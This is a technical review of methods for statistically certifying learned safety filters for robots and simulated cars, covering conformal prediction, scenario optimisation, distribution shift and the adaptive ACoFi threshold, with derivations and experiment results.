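*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) checks neural approximations of reachable tubes. A reachable tube is the set of starting states from which a system cannot avoid failure within a fixed time. The states outside it form the safe set, but a network that approximates the tube will mistakenly put some unsafe states in that set. The simplest correction is to count a state as safe only if its learned value exceeds a threshold above zero. To test a threshold, Lin and Bansal sample $N$ states at random from the resulting safe set, simulate the learned backup policy from each one, and count the failures, $k$.

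They then choose an unsafe share $p$ large enough that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{N-i} \le \beta .$$

The left side is the chance of $k$ or fewer failures if a share $p$ of the set is unsafe. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true unsafe share is therefore at most $p$. Lin and Bansal derive this bound from split conformal prediction, scoring each run by the negative of its worst margin. They also derive it from scenario optimisation, which chooses designs using randomly sampled constraints, and prove that split conformal problems reduce to scenario problems in general. For a simple count of failures, the bound is the same as the textbook exact confidence limit for a proportion.

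Their main example has three simulated cars that travel at constant speed and can only steer, which gives nine state variables. Out of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision. With $\beta = 10^{-16}$, at least 99.974% of the set is safe. Their earlier method, which accepted only sets with no failures in the sample, certified 99.999%, but for a set with a volume of 0.56 instead of 0.81. Tolerating a few failures enlarged the usable set by 45%.

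Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, weighting overestimates of safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. At a required level of 99.99%, retraining enlarged the safe set by 2.3% for the cars and by 9.6% for a rocket landing. When the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones, the original network gave no set that passed, while the retrained one gave a set with a volume of 0.19.

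These percentages are averages, like the coverage of split conformal prediction, so a car that often starts in an unsafe part of the set will fail more often than the certificate implies.

Running millions of simulations is also impractical for many systems. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tests states near the edge of the learned safe set, where errors are most likely, and updates the value after each result. States chosen this way are not exchangeable with random ones, so the method uses a separate random sample to calibrate its estimate of where the value is wrong. In a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, it needed fewer samples than Lin and Bansal's methods and produced more accurate sets.

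*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where nobody can write down a failure function to simulate against. Instead, a person watches the robot and stops any trial run that becomes unsafe. A warning system then raises an alert when the robot comes close to a state where the person stopped a run. Conformal prediction sets the distance that triggers an alert so that the system misses at most a chosen share of future unsafe runs. The method can work with as few as 25 unsafe examples. However, its guarantee applies to the policy that the person watched, and may not hold once a backup policy acts on the warnings, because the robot then visits different states.

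### Calibrating the switch, then testing the whole policy

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) deal with this problem in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* by calibrating twice. In the first stage, they take one random state from each of 10,000 simulated runs and follow the learned backup policy from there for up to 200 steps. Each state's score is how much the network overestimated the value that the backup policy achieved, or zero if it did not overestimate. The margin $q$ is the conformal quantile of these scores. The filter then allows the task policy's action only if the predicted value of the next state exceeds $q$, which replaces the threshold that users of earlier filters had to guess.

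The achieved value comes largely from the simulated run, but it is still discounted and so keeps the optimistic bias. Taking one state per run makes the scores independent of each other. As Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge, however, the new margin still changes which states the system meets. In the second stage they therefore freeze the complete filter, draw $N$ fresh starting states, run the system from each one, and count the $k$ runs that enter a failure state. They state the result as

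$$\Pr(\text{a new run is safe}) \sim \text{Beta}(N-k,\ k+1).$$

With 1,000 runs and 10 failures, the distribution is Beta(990, 11), which has a mean of 98.9% and a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points. Its 5th percentile gives a lower limit of about 98.3%, the same exact limit that Lin and Bansal's formula gives at $\beta = 0.05$. The true probability is a fixed number, and the Beta distribution is used to calculate confidence limits for it.

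The test case was a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with two other vehicles, one of them oncoming, and a task policy that did not try to avoid either. Tabbara and colleagues trained five value networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and ran 50 trials with each at $\alpha = 0.06$.

| Filter | Margin $q$ | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 46% |
| Network 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
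| Network 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Network 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Network 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Network 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| All five, best one chosen at each step | n/a | 4% |

The larger a network's margin, the higher its violation rate. A large margin indicated an inaccurate network, and the extra caution did not make up for the inaccuracy. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the caution may even have done harm, because the backup policy took over during training only when the car was about to enter the unsafe set. With a large margin, it had to drive from states it had rarely seen. Lowering $\alpha$, which raises the margin, did not steadily reduce violations either, although with 50 trials a single run changes the violation rate by two percentage points.

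The combined filter did almost as well as the best single network, and using it does not require knowing which network is best. It lets the task policy continue if any of the five lower bounds is above zero. If each bound is too high 6% of the time, at least one could be too high up to 30% of the time, so the first stage's guarantee does not carry over to the combined filter. The second stage does not depend on that guarantee because it tests the combined filter directly.

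### A probability for the whole run

Long-run coverage limits the rate of misses per step, whereas the second-stage test gives the share of runs that stay safe from start to finish. Because the test counts actual failures, its result includes the effects of a poor backup policy, a biased safety value and a badly chosen margin. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, but the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in deployment.

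To show with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of runs are safe, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Retraining the network or changing the margin afterwards produces a new policy, which needs a new test. A test of 50 runs shows much less. The combined filter failed in two of its 50 runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that at least 88% of its runs are safe.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

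Tests can only include conditions that somebody thought of, and conditions outside the training data are especially dangerous for a latent safety filter because its world model may predict something familiar and harmless. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain danger zone. When the world model predicted a drive into that zone, the car in the prediction jumped to a safe place.

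Their filter, UNISafe, counts unfamiliar transitions as failures. Several networks each predict the next latent state, and the filter measures their disagreement, $u$. Each network also predicts how much random variation to expect, and the measure subtracts this, so that ordinary randomness does not count as unfamiliarity. The failure function becomes

$$\tilde l(z,u) = \min\{\, l(z),\ \kappa(\bar u - u) \,\},$$

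where $z$ is the latent state, $\bar u$ is the highest disagreement allowed and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The filter learns its safety value from this function, so the backup policy steers away from states that lead to unfamiliar ones.

Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold $\bar u$. For each held-out run, the algorithm finds a high percentile of the run's disagreement values, such as the 95th, and then takes a conformal quantile of these percentiles across runs. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, a new run from the training distribution will have no more than 5% of its transitions flagged as unfamiliar. This limits false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because nobody has examples of those to calibrate on.

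The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. In a test where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it classified correctly to 43%.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the task policy alone failed in 41% of runs. It failed in 30% with the earlier latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues, and in 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the earlier filter. It also left 8% of runs without success or failure, compared with 1%. A variant that did not subtract the expected randomness reduced failures to 18%, but 28% of its runs timed out. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 action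 sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the earlier filter.

Unfamiliar situations are not always dangerous, however. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues varied the physics of a simulated cart that balances a pole. Many settings produced movements very unlike those in training, but the controller kept the pole up.

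UNISafe can also miss a dangerous change that looks familiar, because its measure of disagreement depends only on the current latent state and the proposed action. A cart with worn brakes looks just like one with good brakes, so the networks' predictions of where it will stop still agree, but they are all wrong. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances occur during use.

### What a shift does to a fixed guarantee

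The loss of coverage under a shift has a simple upper limit. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)| .$$

"The prediction set covers the outcome" is one such event, and so is "the run is safe". If its probability is at least $1-\alpha$ under the test conditions $P$, then under the conditions of use $Q$ it is at least

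$$1-\alpha-d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

A filter certified at 98.3% could therefore fall to 88.3% after a shift of 0.1. This worst case occurs when the whole shift moves probability from safe runs to unsafe ones, whereas a shift towards easier conditions does not lower the safety rate.

The distance depends on what the engineer compares. If the brakes lose even a little force, no braking run matches any earlier run, and the distance between the two sets of trajectories can reach its maximum of 1. The distance between the conformity scores, or between the shares of failed runs, may still be small, and the engineer can use either one in the inequality. Small changes also accumulate over a run. If 1% of steps go differently, independently of one another, 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one such step.

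Robust conformal prediction builds this loss into the margin. The user assumes that the scores will shift by no more than some distance $r$. If that distance is measured in total variation, the user takes the quantile at $1-\alpha+r$ instead of $1-\alpha$. The stopping-distance robot, with its 19 calibration errors, had a margin of 31 cm at $\alpha = 0.1$. Allowing for a shift of 0.05 raises the margin to the 95% quantile, which is the largest of the 19 errors, 58 cm. With only 19 errors, allowing for any larger shift gives an infinite margin. More data would allow for larger shifts, but $r$ must stay below $\alpha$, because 90% coverage under a shift of 0.1 would require a bound that no score ever exceeds.

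### Shifts larger than any bound

Lin and colleagues compared these methods on a monitor that predicts collisions five steps ahead. A network forecasts the car's path. The monitor computes the smallest clearance along that path, subtracts a conformal margin, and sounds an alarm if the result is negative. One simulated car drove round a square of hallways, and the researchers then removed some of its 21 distance-sensor beams or added noise to them. Another drove on a two-lane track with one other vehicle in training and up to five in testing. The coverage target was 0.9. The third column below is the target minus the estimated distance, which is the worst coverage the inequality allows.

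| Setting | Estimated distance | Worst case | Coverage, ordinary conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, unchanged | 0.142 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Three beams missing | 0.169 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Five beams missing | 0.209 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Noise up to 0.9 | 0.251 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Noise up to 1.0 | 0.243 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Track, unchanged | 0.159 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Up to two other vehicles | 0.308 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
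| Up to three | 0.354 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Up to four | 0.378 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Up to five | 0.454 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

For robust conformal prediction, Lin and colleagues assumed the largest shifts that their calibration data could support, 0.08 in the hallway and 0.03 on the track. Every measured shift exceeded 0.1, the limit for any bound at this target. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 0.9 coverage only in the unchanged hallway. Retraining the forecaster on its worst errors raised coverage to 0.91 with beams missing, but coverage still fell short in the other shifted settings.

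The distance exceeded the limit even in the unchanged settings, so Lin and colleagues conclude that it isn't safe to assume a small shift in practice. Part of that distance may be estimation noise, though. The calibration sets held one score per validation run, and validation runs were only 15% of the 407 hallway runs and 15% of the 67 track runs. With samples this small, two sets of scores can differ noticeably even when they come from the same distribution.

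The results for robust conformal prediction are harder to interpret. Before retraining, the method covered only 0.36 to 0.52 of outcomes, including 0.41 in the unchanged hallway, where the ordinary method covered 0.92. The robust correction only enlarges the margin, which cannot reduce coverage on the same data, so the shift cannot explain the low coverage. The paper gives no other explanation. The measured distances are better evidence against assumed bounds than these coverage figures are.

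Adaptive conformal inference kept its coverage within the theoretical limits in all settings, but the monitor was not always useful. With five beams missing, it warned of 56% of collisions, the same as the ordinary method. Average coverage can be on target even when the margin is too small just before a crash. Retraining the forecaster raised the share of collisions that the monitor warned of to 94%, but lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 92% to 76%.

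### Generating new calibration data

If the new conditions are recognisable, engineers can also replace the calibration data. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the shift depends on a quantity the robot can observe, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model to generate forecast errors typical of each value of that quantity. During deployment, the robot measures the quantity, generates several hundred artificial errors for that value, and uses them to calibrate its margins.

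The artificial errors will not be exactly right, so robust conformal prediction covers the remaining gap, which should be much smaller than the gap between the old and new conditions. For their experiments, Rahaman and colleagues measured the remaining gap by the largest distance any score must move to turn one distribution into the other. If no score moves by more than 10 cm, adding 10 cm to the margin is enough. This measure suits a shift that changes every score slightly, for which the total variation distance could be close to 1.

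Each score is the largest scaled forecast error in a run, across all other agents and all steps ahead, so the guarantee covers the whole run if the planner always finds a feasible path. In the simulation, two other agents moved along a two-lane corridor and drifted sideways by increasing amounts across ten environments. The researchers trained the diffusion model on five environments and kept the other five for testing. When the robot planned its route once at the start, fixed calibration data led to frequent collisions, and generated data without the robust correction led to some. With the correction, coverage met the 90% target and the robot was almost always safe in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions with the other two methods, even where coverage was poor.

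Generating the data takes time. With 500 to 1,000 artificial errors, each planning step took up to half a second, within the one-second limit that Rahaman and colleagues set. But the simulated robot moves in steps of an eighth of a second, so a real one might need faster hardware. The method also needs some real data from each kind of environment, or from similar ones, to estimate the remaining gap. Worn brakes would make it fail unless some sensor reading revealed the wear. It also calibrates forecasts of other agents, whose movements are easier to record than the true safety value of a state. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) computes the safety values themselves in advance, for disturbances that vary over time, such as the gusts a drone meets as it flies through a city.

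### How many safe actions a calibrated filter refuses

A filter can meet any limit on accepted hazards by refusing nearly everything. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, from November 2026, measures how much a latent filter has to refuse because of what its encoder leaves out. The paper groups similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell, and accepts no hazard in the recorded data, must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including its safe actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions in such cells.

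The experiment used a ball in a U-shaped maze, with a randomly placed block that only the camera could see. The researchers built three filters that differ in how they use the safety labels, and calibrated each to accept a hazard with at most 2% probability.

| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
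| The world model itself, along with its usual task | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, consistent with the calibration guarantee. But the first two accepted a far larger share of the hazards caused by the block, because their encoders had largely discarded information about it. Their overall rate stayed low because it also includes hazards from the walls, which can be avoided using the ball's position. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other, the first filter never distinguished the two. The filter with the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs.

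Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of its runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The separate encoder cut the collision rate to 7% without reducing the share of goals reached. The other two filters had fewer collisions, 4% and 1%, mainly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

When given the exact positions and speeds of everything in the maze, the same kind of classifier still refused 26% of safe actions, so missing information does not account for all the refusals. A stricter limit also leads to many more refusals. At 0.2% instead of 2%, the three filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions. The evidence comes from a single maze and a single world model. The calibration data came from random actions, so the 2% guarantee does not yet extend to the different actions a planner proposes.

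## April 2026: a learned safety filter that adjusts its threshold from its own errors

Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi) adjusts the threshold of a learned safety filter while the robot is running. Huriot and colleagues released the method in April 2026 and presented it in June at L4DC, a conference on machine learning and control. At every step, ACoFi recalculates the score that a task action needs to go ahead. The safety network and the backup policy do not change after training.

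The true safety value of an action is unknown until the run ends, so ACoFi compares each prediction with the network's own training target, which the robot can compute one step later. This comparison measures how much the estimate changed after one more observation, which may differ from how wrong the estimate was.

### One step of the algorithm

The robot takes action $a_t$ in latent state $s_t$, with a predicted safety value of $Q(s_t,a_t)$. The encoder turns the next camera image into a new latent state, $s_{t+1}$. The algorithm then does the following, where $l_t$ is short for $l(s_t)$.

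1. It computes the target, $R_t = (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma \min\{\,l_t,\ V(s_{t+1})\,\}$.
2. It scores the prediction by how far it overestimated the target, $S_t = \max\{\,Q(s_t,a_t) - R_t,\ 0\,\}$.
3. It records a miss, $\text{err}_t = 1$, if the score exceeds the current margin $q_t$, and updates the working level as in 2021: $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$.
4. It adds $S_t$ to the history of scores and takes the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of that history as the new margin, $q_{t+1}$.
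5. It asks the task policy for an action $a$ and uses that action only if

$$Q(s_{t+1},a) \ \ge\ q_{t+1} + \gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)\,l_{t+1}.$$

Otherwise the backup policy acts. The constant $\varepsilon$ is the lowest learned value the user will accept, as in the fixed-threshold rule.

The score ignores underestimates of safety, which cost only some lost time.

The history keeps every score since the start of the run, from both the task policy and the backup policy. The margin therefore depends partly on how well the network predicted the backup policy's actions, even though it applies only to task actions. Gibbs and Candès, by contrast, kept only the last 1,250 trading days. After a shift late in the run, the new scores are at first a small part of the history, so most of the adjustment has to come from changes in the working level.

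### Where the threshold comes from

The aim is to keep the learned value of the next state at or above $\varepsilon$. The minimum in the target is never larger than $V(s_{t+1})$, so

$$R_t \le (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V(s_{t+1}) \ge \frac{R_t - (1-\gamma)\,l_t}{\gamma}.$$

If $R_t$ is at least $\gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)l_t$, the next value is at least $\varepsilon$. Because $R_t$ is not yet known when the robot chooses its action, ACoFi uses a cautious estimate of it, the predicted value minus the margin. The last step of the algorithm therefore tests whether this estimate is at least $\gamma\varepsilon + (1-\gamma)l_t$.

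Even when the margin is zero, the threshold is higher than $\varepsilon$ if the present distance to failure exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $l = 10$, it is $0.098 + 0.2 = 0.298$, about three times the fixed threshold. The extra amount, $(1-\gamma)(l-\varepsilon)$, compensates for the share of the present distance that discounting mixes into $Q$ and does not depend on adaptation. Because the margin is never negative, ACoFi is at least as strict as the fixed rule with the same $\varepsilon$ in any state where $l \ge \varepsilon$.

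### When the margin is infinite or zero

ACoFi uses the corrected quantile of split conformal prediction, so with $n$ scores in the history, the margin is infinite whenever $\alpha_{t+1}$ is below $1/(n+1)$. No task action can then pass the test, so the backup policy takes over and the round cannot be a miss.

This happens at the start of every run that begins with an empty history. The first margin is zero by definition, so any overestimate counts as a miss. At $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the margin is then infinite for the next three steps if the first round was a cover, and for the next four if it was a miss. Huriot and colleagues advise starting with an action that is likely to be safe, because there is no record yet of how accurate the network is. Once the history is long, five misses in a row from a level of 0.2 make the margin infinite again.

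At the other extreme, a level above 1 gives a margin of zero. The original method would return an empty set here, which guarantees a miss, but ACoFi's zero margin produces a miss only if the network overestimates. If the network overestimates on fewer than a fifth of steps at $\alpha = 0.2$, the level keeps rising without limit. After 300 steps without an overestimate, a level that began at 0.2 would be at 3.2. It would then take 55 misses in a row to bring the level down to 1, and the margin would be zero throughout.

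### Six steps with invented numbers

This example is invented, except for the settings $\gamma = 0.98$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, which Huriot and colleagues used for their simulated car. A car drives towards an obstacle on a road that becomes slippery at step 2. The history already holds nine scores: four zeros, then 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Earlier misses have lowered the working level to 0.15.

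| Step | Distance $l_t$ | Level $\alpha_t$ | Margin $q_t$ | Threshold | $Q$ of task action | Who drives | Score $S_t$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4.0 | Task | 0.08 | cover |
| 2 | 4.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 3.8 | Task | 0.68 | miss |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 3.0 | Task | 0.87 | miss |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.8 | Backup | 0.97 | miss |
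| 5 | 2.0 | 0.04 | infinite | infinite | 1.0 | Backup | 0.08 | cover |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.05 | infinite | infinite | 0.9 | Backup | 0.00 | cover |

At step 2 the network predicts 3.8, but the car slides further than expected, and the learned value of the next state is only 3.1. The target is $0.02 \times 4.2 + 0.98 \times 3.1 = 3.12$, so the score is 0.68. This exceeds the margin of 0.40 and counts as a miss. The level falls to 0.12, and the margin rises to 0.68, the largest score so far.

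Another miss follows at step 3. At step 4 the task action has a predicted value of 0.8, which would satisfy a fixed threshold of 0.1, but ACoFi now requires 1.02 and switches to the backup policy. The backup action has a predicted value of 2.1, but the car slides again, so step 4 is also a miss. The level drops to 0.04, which makes the margin infinite, as does any level below $1/14$ (about 0.07) when the history has 13 scores. The backup policy keeps control through step 7, while the level rises by 0.01 a step and the history grows. At step 8 the margin is finite again, at 0.97.

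The threshold rose after the first miss, at step 2, but the backup policy took over only after the second. ACoFi could detect both misses because the learned value dropped one step later. If the value had not dropped, the scores would have stayed near zero and the threshold would not have risen.

### Why the lower bound usually holds

Before each action, the algorithm can compute a lower bound on the learned value of the next state:

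$$B_t = \frac{Q(s_t,a_t) - q_t - (1-\gamma)\,l_t}{\gamma}.$$

A task action passes the test exactly when $B_t \ge \varepsilon$. Huriot and colleagues' main theorem is that, in the long run, the next learned value is $B_t$ or higher on at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of steps.

The proof shows that every failure of the bound is also a miss. Suppose the bound fails, so that $V(s_{t+1}) < B_t$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and rearranging gives

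$$Q(s_t,a_t) - q_t \ >\ (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \ \ge\ R_t .$$

The second inequality is the one behind the threshold. The two together say that the prediction exceeded its target by more than $q_t$, which is the definition of a miss. The bound therefore fails no more often than misses occur, and averaging over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \ge B_t\big] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t .$$

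It remains to limit the misses. Huriot and colleagues cite the two-sided bound of 2021, whose upper limit on the level depends on the empty set that ACoFi gave up. But the theorem only needs a limit on having too many misses, and that half still holds, because an infinite margin rules out misses before the level reaches zero. A single miss can take the level no lower than $-\lambda(1-\alpha)$, so the same sum of updates as before gives

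$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t \ \le\ \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}{\lambda T}.$$

At $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a run of 600 steps can contain at most 124 misses, so the lower bound holds on at least 476 steps. That count includes any steps with an infinite margin, where the lower bound is minus infinity and always holds.

In the invented example, the bound at step 1 is 3.57 and the next value is 3.9, so the bound holds. At step 2, the bound is 3.38 and the next value is 3.1, so the bound fails. A miss can occur even when the bound holds, because the target can be low when the present distance $l_t$ is smaller than the next learned value.

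ACoFi allows the task policy to act only if $B_t \ge \varepsilon$. If the next learned value then falls below $\varepsilon$, it is also below $B_t$, so the bound has failed. In the long run, this happens on at most a share $\alpha$ of all steps, including those when the backup policy is in control. Huriot and colleagues call this a "soft safety guarantee" because it applies to the learned value and permits some violations.

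### A car with noisy speed and steering

The first experiment used a simulated Dubins car, a standard simplified vehicle that here moved forward at a constant speed and could only steer left, steer right or go straight. The filter received camera images of the car from above. The task policy steered towards a goal in the top right of the arena and ignored the two obstacles on the way. Each time the car reached the goal, it restarted from a random position in the lower left. A run ended when the car had reached the goal five times or after 1,000 steps.

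Huriot and colleagues trained DINO-WM, a world model built on a pre-trained image encoder, on trajectories they recorded from a random policy. They then trained the safety network on the encoder's output. The network's values ranged from −7.5 to 27.5. They set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ because the fixed-threshold filter balanced safety and goal-reaching best at that value, and they used the same $\varepsilon$ for ACoFi.

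In training, the car always moved exactly as commanded. In three of the four test conditions, the simulator added noise. It drew the speed at each step uniformly between zero and twice the training speed, added a random turn of up to one full steering command in either direction, or did both. A car commanded to go straight could therefore turn as sharply as one commanded to turn. The disturbances were the same for each filter. The table gives averages over 16 runs. A step counts as unsafe if its learned value is $\varepsilon$ or below.

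| Condition | Policy | Lowest learned value | Unsafe steps | Backup steps | Steps in run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Task only | −1.311 | 15.0 | n/a | 603.4 |
| | Fixed threshold | 0.040 | 1.2 | 10.2 | 603.9 |
| | ACoFi | 0.194 | 0.0 | 22.3 | 605.4 |
| Noisy speed | Task only | −1.346 | 15.2 | n/a | 603.3 |
| | Fixed threshold | −0.087 | 3.8 | 13.9 | 608.2 |
| | ACoFi | 0.158 | 2.0 | 22.2 | 605.1 |
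| Noisy steering | Task only | −1.625 | 19.9 | n/a | 605.1 |
| | Fixed threshold | −0.277 | 4.8 | 18.4 | 606.3 |
| | ACoFi | 0.000 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 607.7 |
| Both | Task only | −1.801 | 17.8 | n/a | 607.3 |
| | Fixed threshold | −0.196 | 3.4 | 18.2 | 598.8 |
| | ACoFi | 0.001 | 2.4 | 25.7 | 611.6 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps and a higher average minimum value in every condition. Every car reached the goal five times, and the extra caution added at most about 13 steps to a run. ACoFi used the backup policy more than twice as often as the fixed threshold did when there was no noise, and 40% to 60% more often when there was. If each run began with an empty history, the infinite margins at the start caused three or four of its backup steps.

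The differences are small in absolute terms. With both disturbances, unsafe steps fell from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, or 16 fewer over all 16 runs. Unsafe steps tend to come in groups, because a car that gets too close needs several steps to turn away, so one or two bad runs could account for the whole difference. Huriot and colleagues give no error bars. Another sign of random variation is that, with the fixed threshold, the two disturbances together produced fewer unsafe steps than noisy steering alone.

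These results also don't test the guarantee. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the corollary allows task actions to take the learned value below $\varepsilon$ on a fifth of all steps, but the task policy with no filter spent only about 3% of its steps below $\varepsilon$. The theorem would have held without the improvement, which comes from how the threshold behaves in practice.

The noise was also relatively easy to handle, because it averaged zero and was drawn afresh at every step. The network's estimate of the car's typical speed was therefore still right, and over ten steps the distance travelled would usually be within about 20% of the network's prediction. The experiment did not include errors that always go in the same direction, such as those caused by worn brakes.

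### A car among hazards

The second experiment used CarGoal, a task in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for research on safe reinforcement learning. A car with two separately driven front wheels has to reach a goal while avoiding fixed hazard zones and movable cubes. When it gets there, a new goal appears. The benchmark places the hazards, the first goal and the car at random in each run. The filter worked from camera images, which show only part of the scene.

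This time the shift came from the filter itself, with no added disturbance. Huriot and colleagues had trained the world model and the safety network on 2,000 trajectories of the task policy, which had learned to reach goals through DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Once a filter intervenes, the car visits states that this policy rarely reached alone, and Huriot and colleagues observed that the learned value was wrong in some of those states.

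They ran each policy 25 times for 1,000 steps, with the same layouts for every policy. The fixed threshold was $\varepsilon = 0.01$, again the best compromise for the fixed rule. They tried five target rates for ACoFi but do not state the step size.

| Policy | Lowest learned value | Unsafe steps | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.294 | 287.2 | n/a | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | −0.107 | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
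| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −0.090 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.4$ | −0.075 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.3$ | −0.066 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.2$ | −0.077 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, $\alpha = 0.1$ | −0.060 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

These effects are much larger than in the first experiment. At $\alpha = 0.1$, unsafe steps fell from 140.1 to 19.9 per 1,000, a reduction of 86%, while goals reached per run fell from 1.16 to 0.80. That is a difference of nine goals over 25 runs, and the number of goals shows no clear trend as $\alpha$ changes. Huriot and colleagues regard the trade-off as favourable. But with either filter, the car reached far fewer goals than the almost six per run it reached with no filter.

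The row for $\alpha = 0.4$ is the most convincing. ACoFi had less than a third as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold, used the backup policy slightly less and reached slightly more goals. Since it did not switch more, it must have switched at better moments.

The target rate explains only part of this. Switching from the fixed threshold to ACoFi at $\alpha = 0.5$, which allows misses on half of all steps, removed 86 unsafe steps, and lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 removed another 34. Some of the first drop may be due to the term $(1-\gamma)l$, which the fixed rule lacks. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an obstacle half a metre away doubles the threshold to about 0.02 before the algorithm has adjusted to any errors. Running ACoFi with the margin held at zero would separate the two effects, but the paper does not report this test.

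### What counted as unsafe

Both experiments define "unsafe" by the learned value, not by collisions. For the Dubins car, "unsafe" means that the learned value was not above $\varepsilon$. The text uses the same definition for CarGoal, but the caption to the results uses a learned value below zero. The two definitions are close because $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

The network can assign a low value to a state well away from any obstacle if it predicts a failure later. Huriot and colleagues point out that failure may still be avoidable at that point, because the learned value is only an approximation and one latent state can represent several real ones. The network can also wrongly rate a dangerous state as safe. The filter then lets the task policy continue, and the step isn't counted as unsafe, because the same network both guides the filter and determines which steps count as unsafe.

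The counts also partly reflect how well the backup policy recovers. When the learned value of a state is below $\varepsilon$, the task action almost always fails the test under either rule, and the backup policy takes over. The backup policy was therefore already trying to recover on most of the 140 unsafe steps under the fixed threshold. An earlier handover reduces the count by preventing some entries into low-value states and by making the others shallower and quicker to leave. The corollary concerns only the steps on which a task action causes the entry.

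Collisions could have been counted in both environments. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed-threshold filters on a Dubins car and on CarGoal, and reported the average number of failure states, such as collisions, that the car entered per episode. Two of the three people who developed ACoFi worked on that paper. In Safety-Gymnasium, the simulator records when the car enters a hazard zone and can also record when it touches an object, so safety can be measured without relying on the safety network.

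The failure function $l$ came from the simulator, not from images. For the Dubins car, it was the true distance to the nearest obstacle. For CarGoal, it was the distance measured by the simulator's lidar, a laser range sensor whose readings the car's policies did not receive. ACoFi uses $l$ in every target and threshold, so it needs $l$ during deployment as well as training. A robot with only a camera would have to estimate $l$, for example with a classifier like that of Nakamura and colleagues, and errors in the estimate would then affect both the prediction and the target used to check it.

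### The comparisons that are missing

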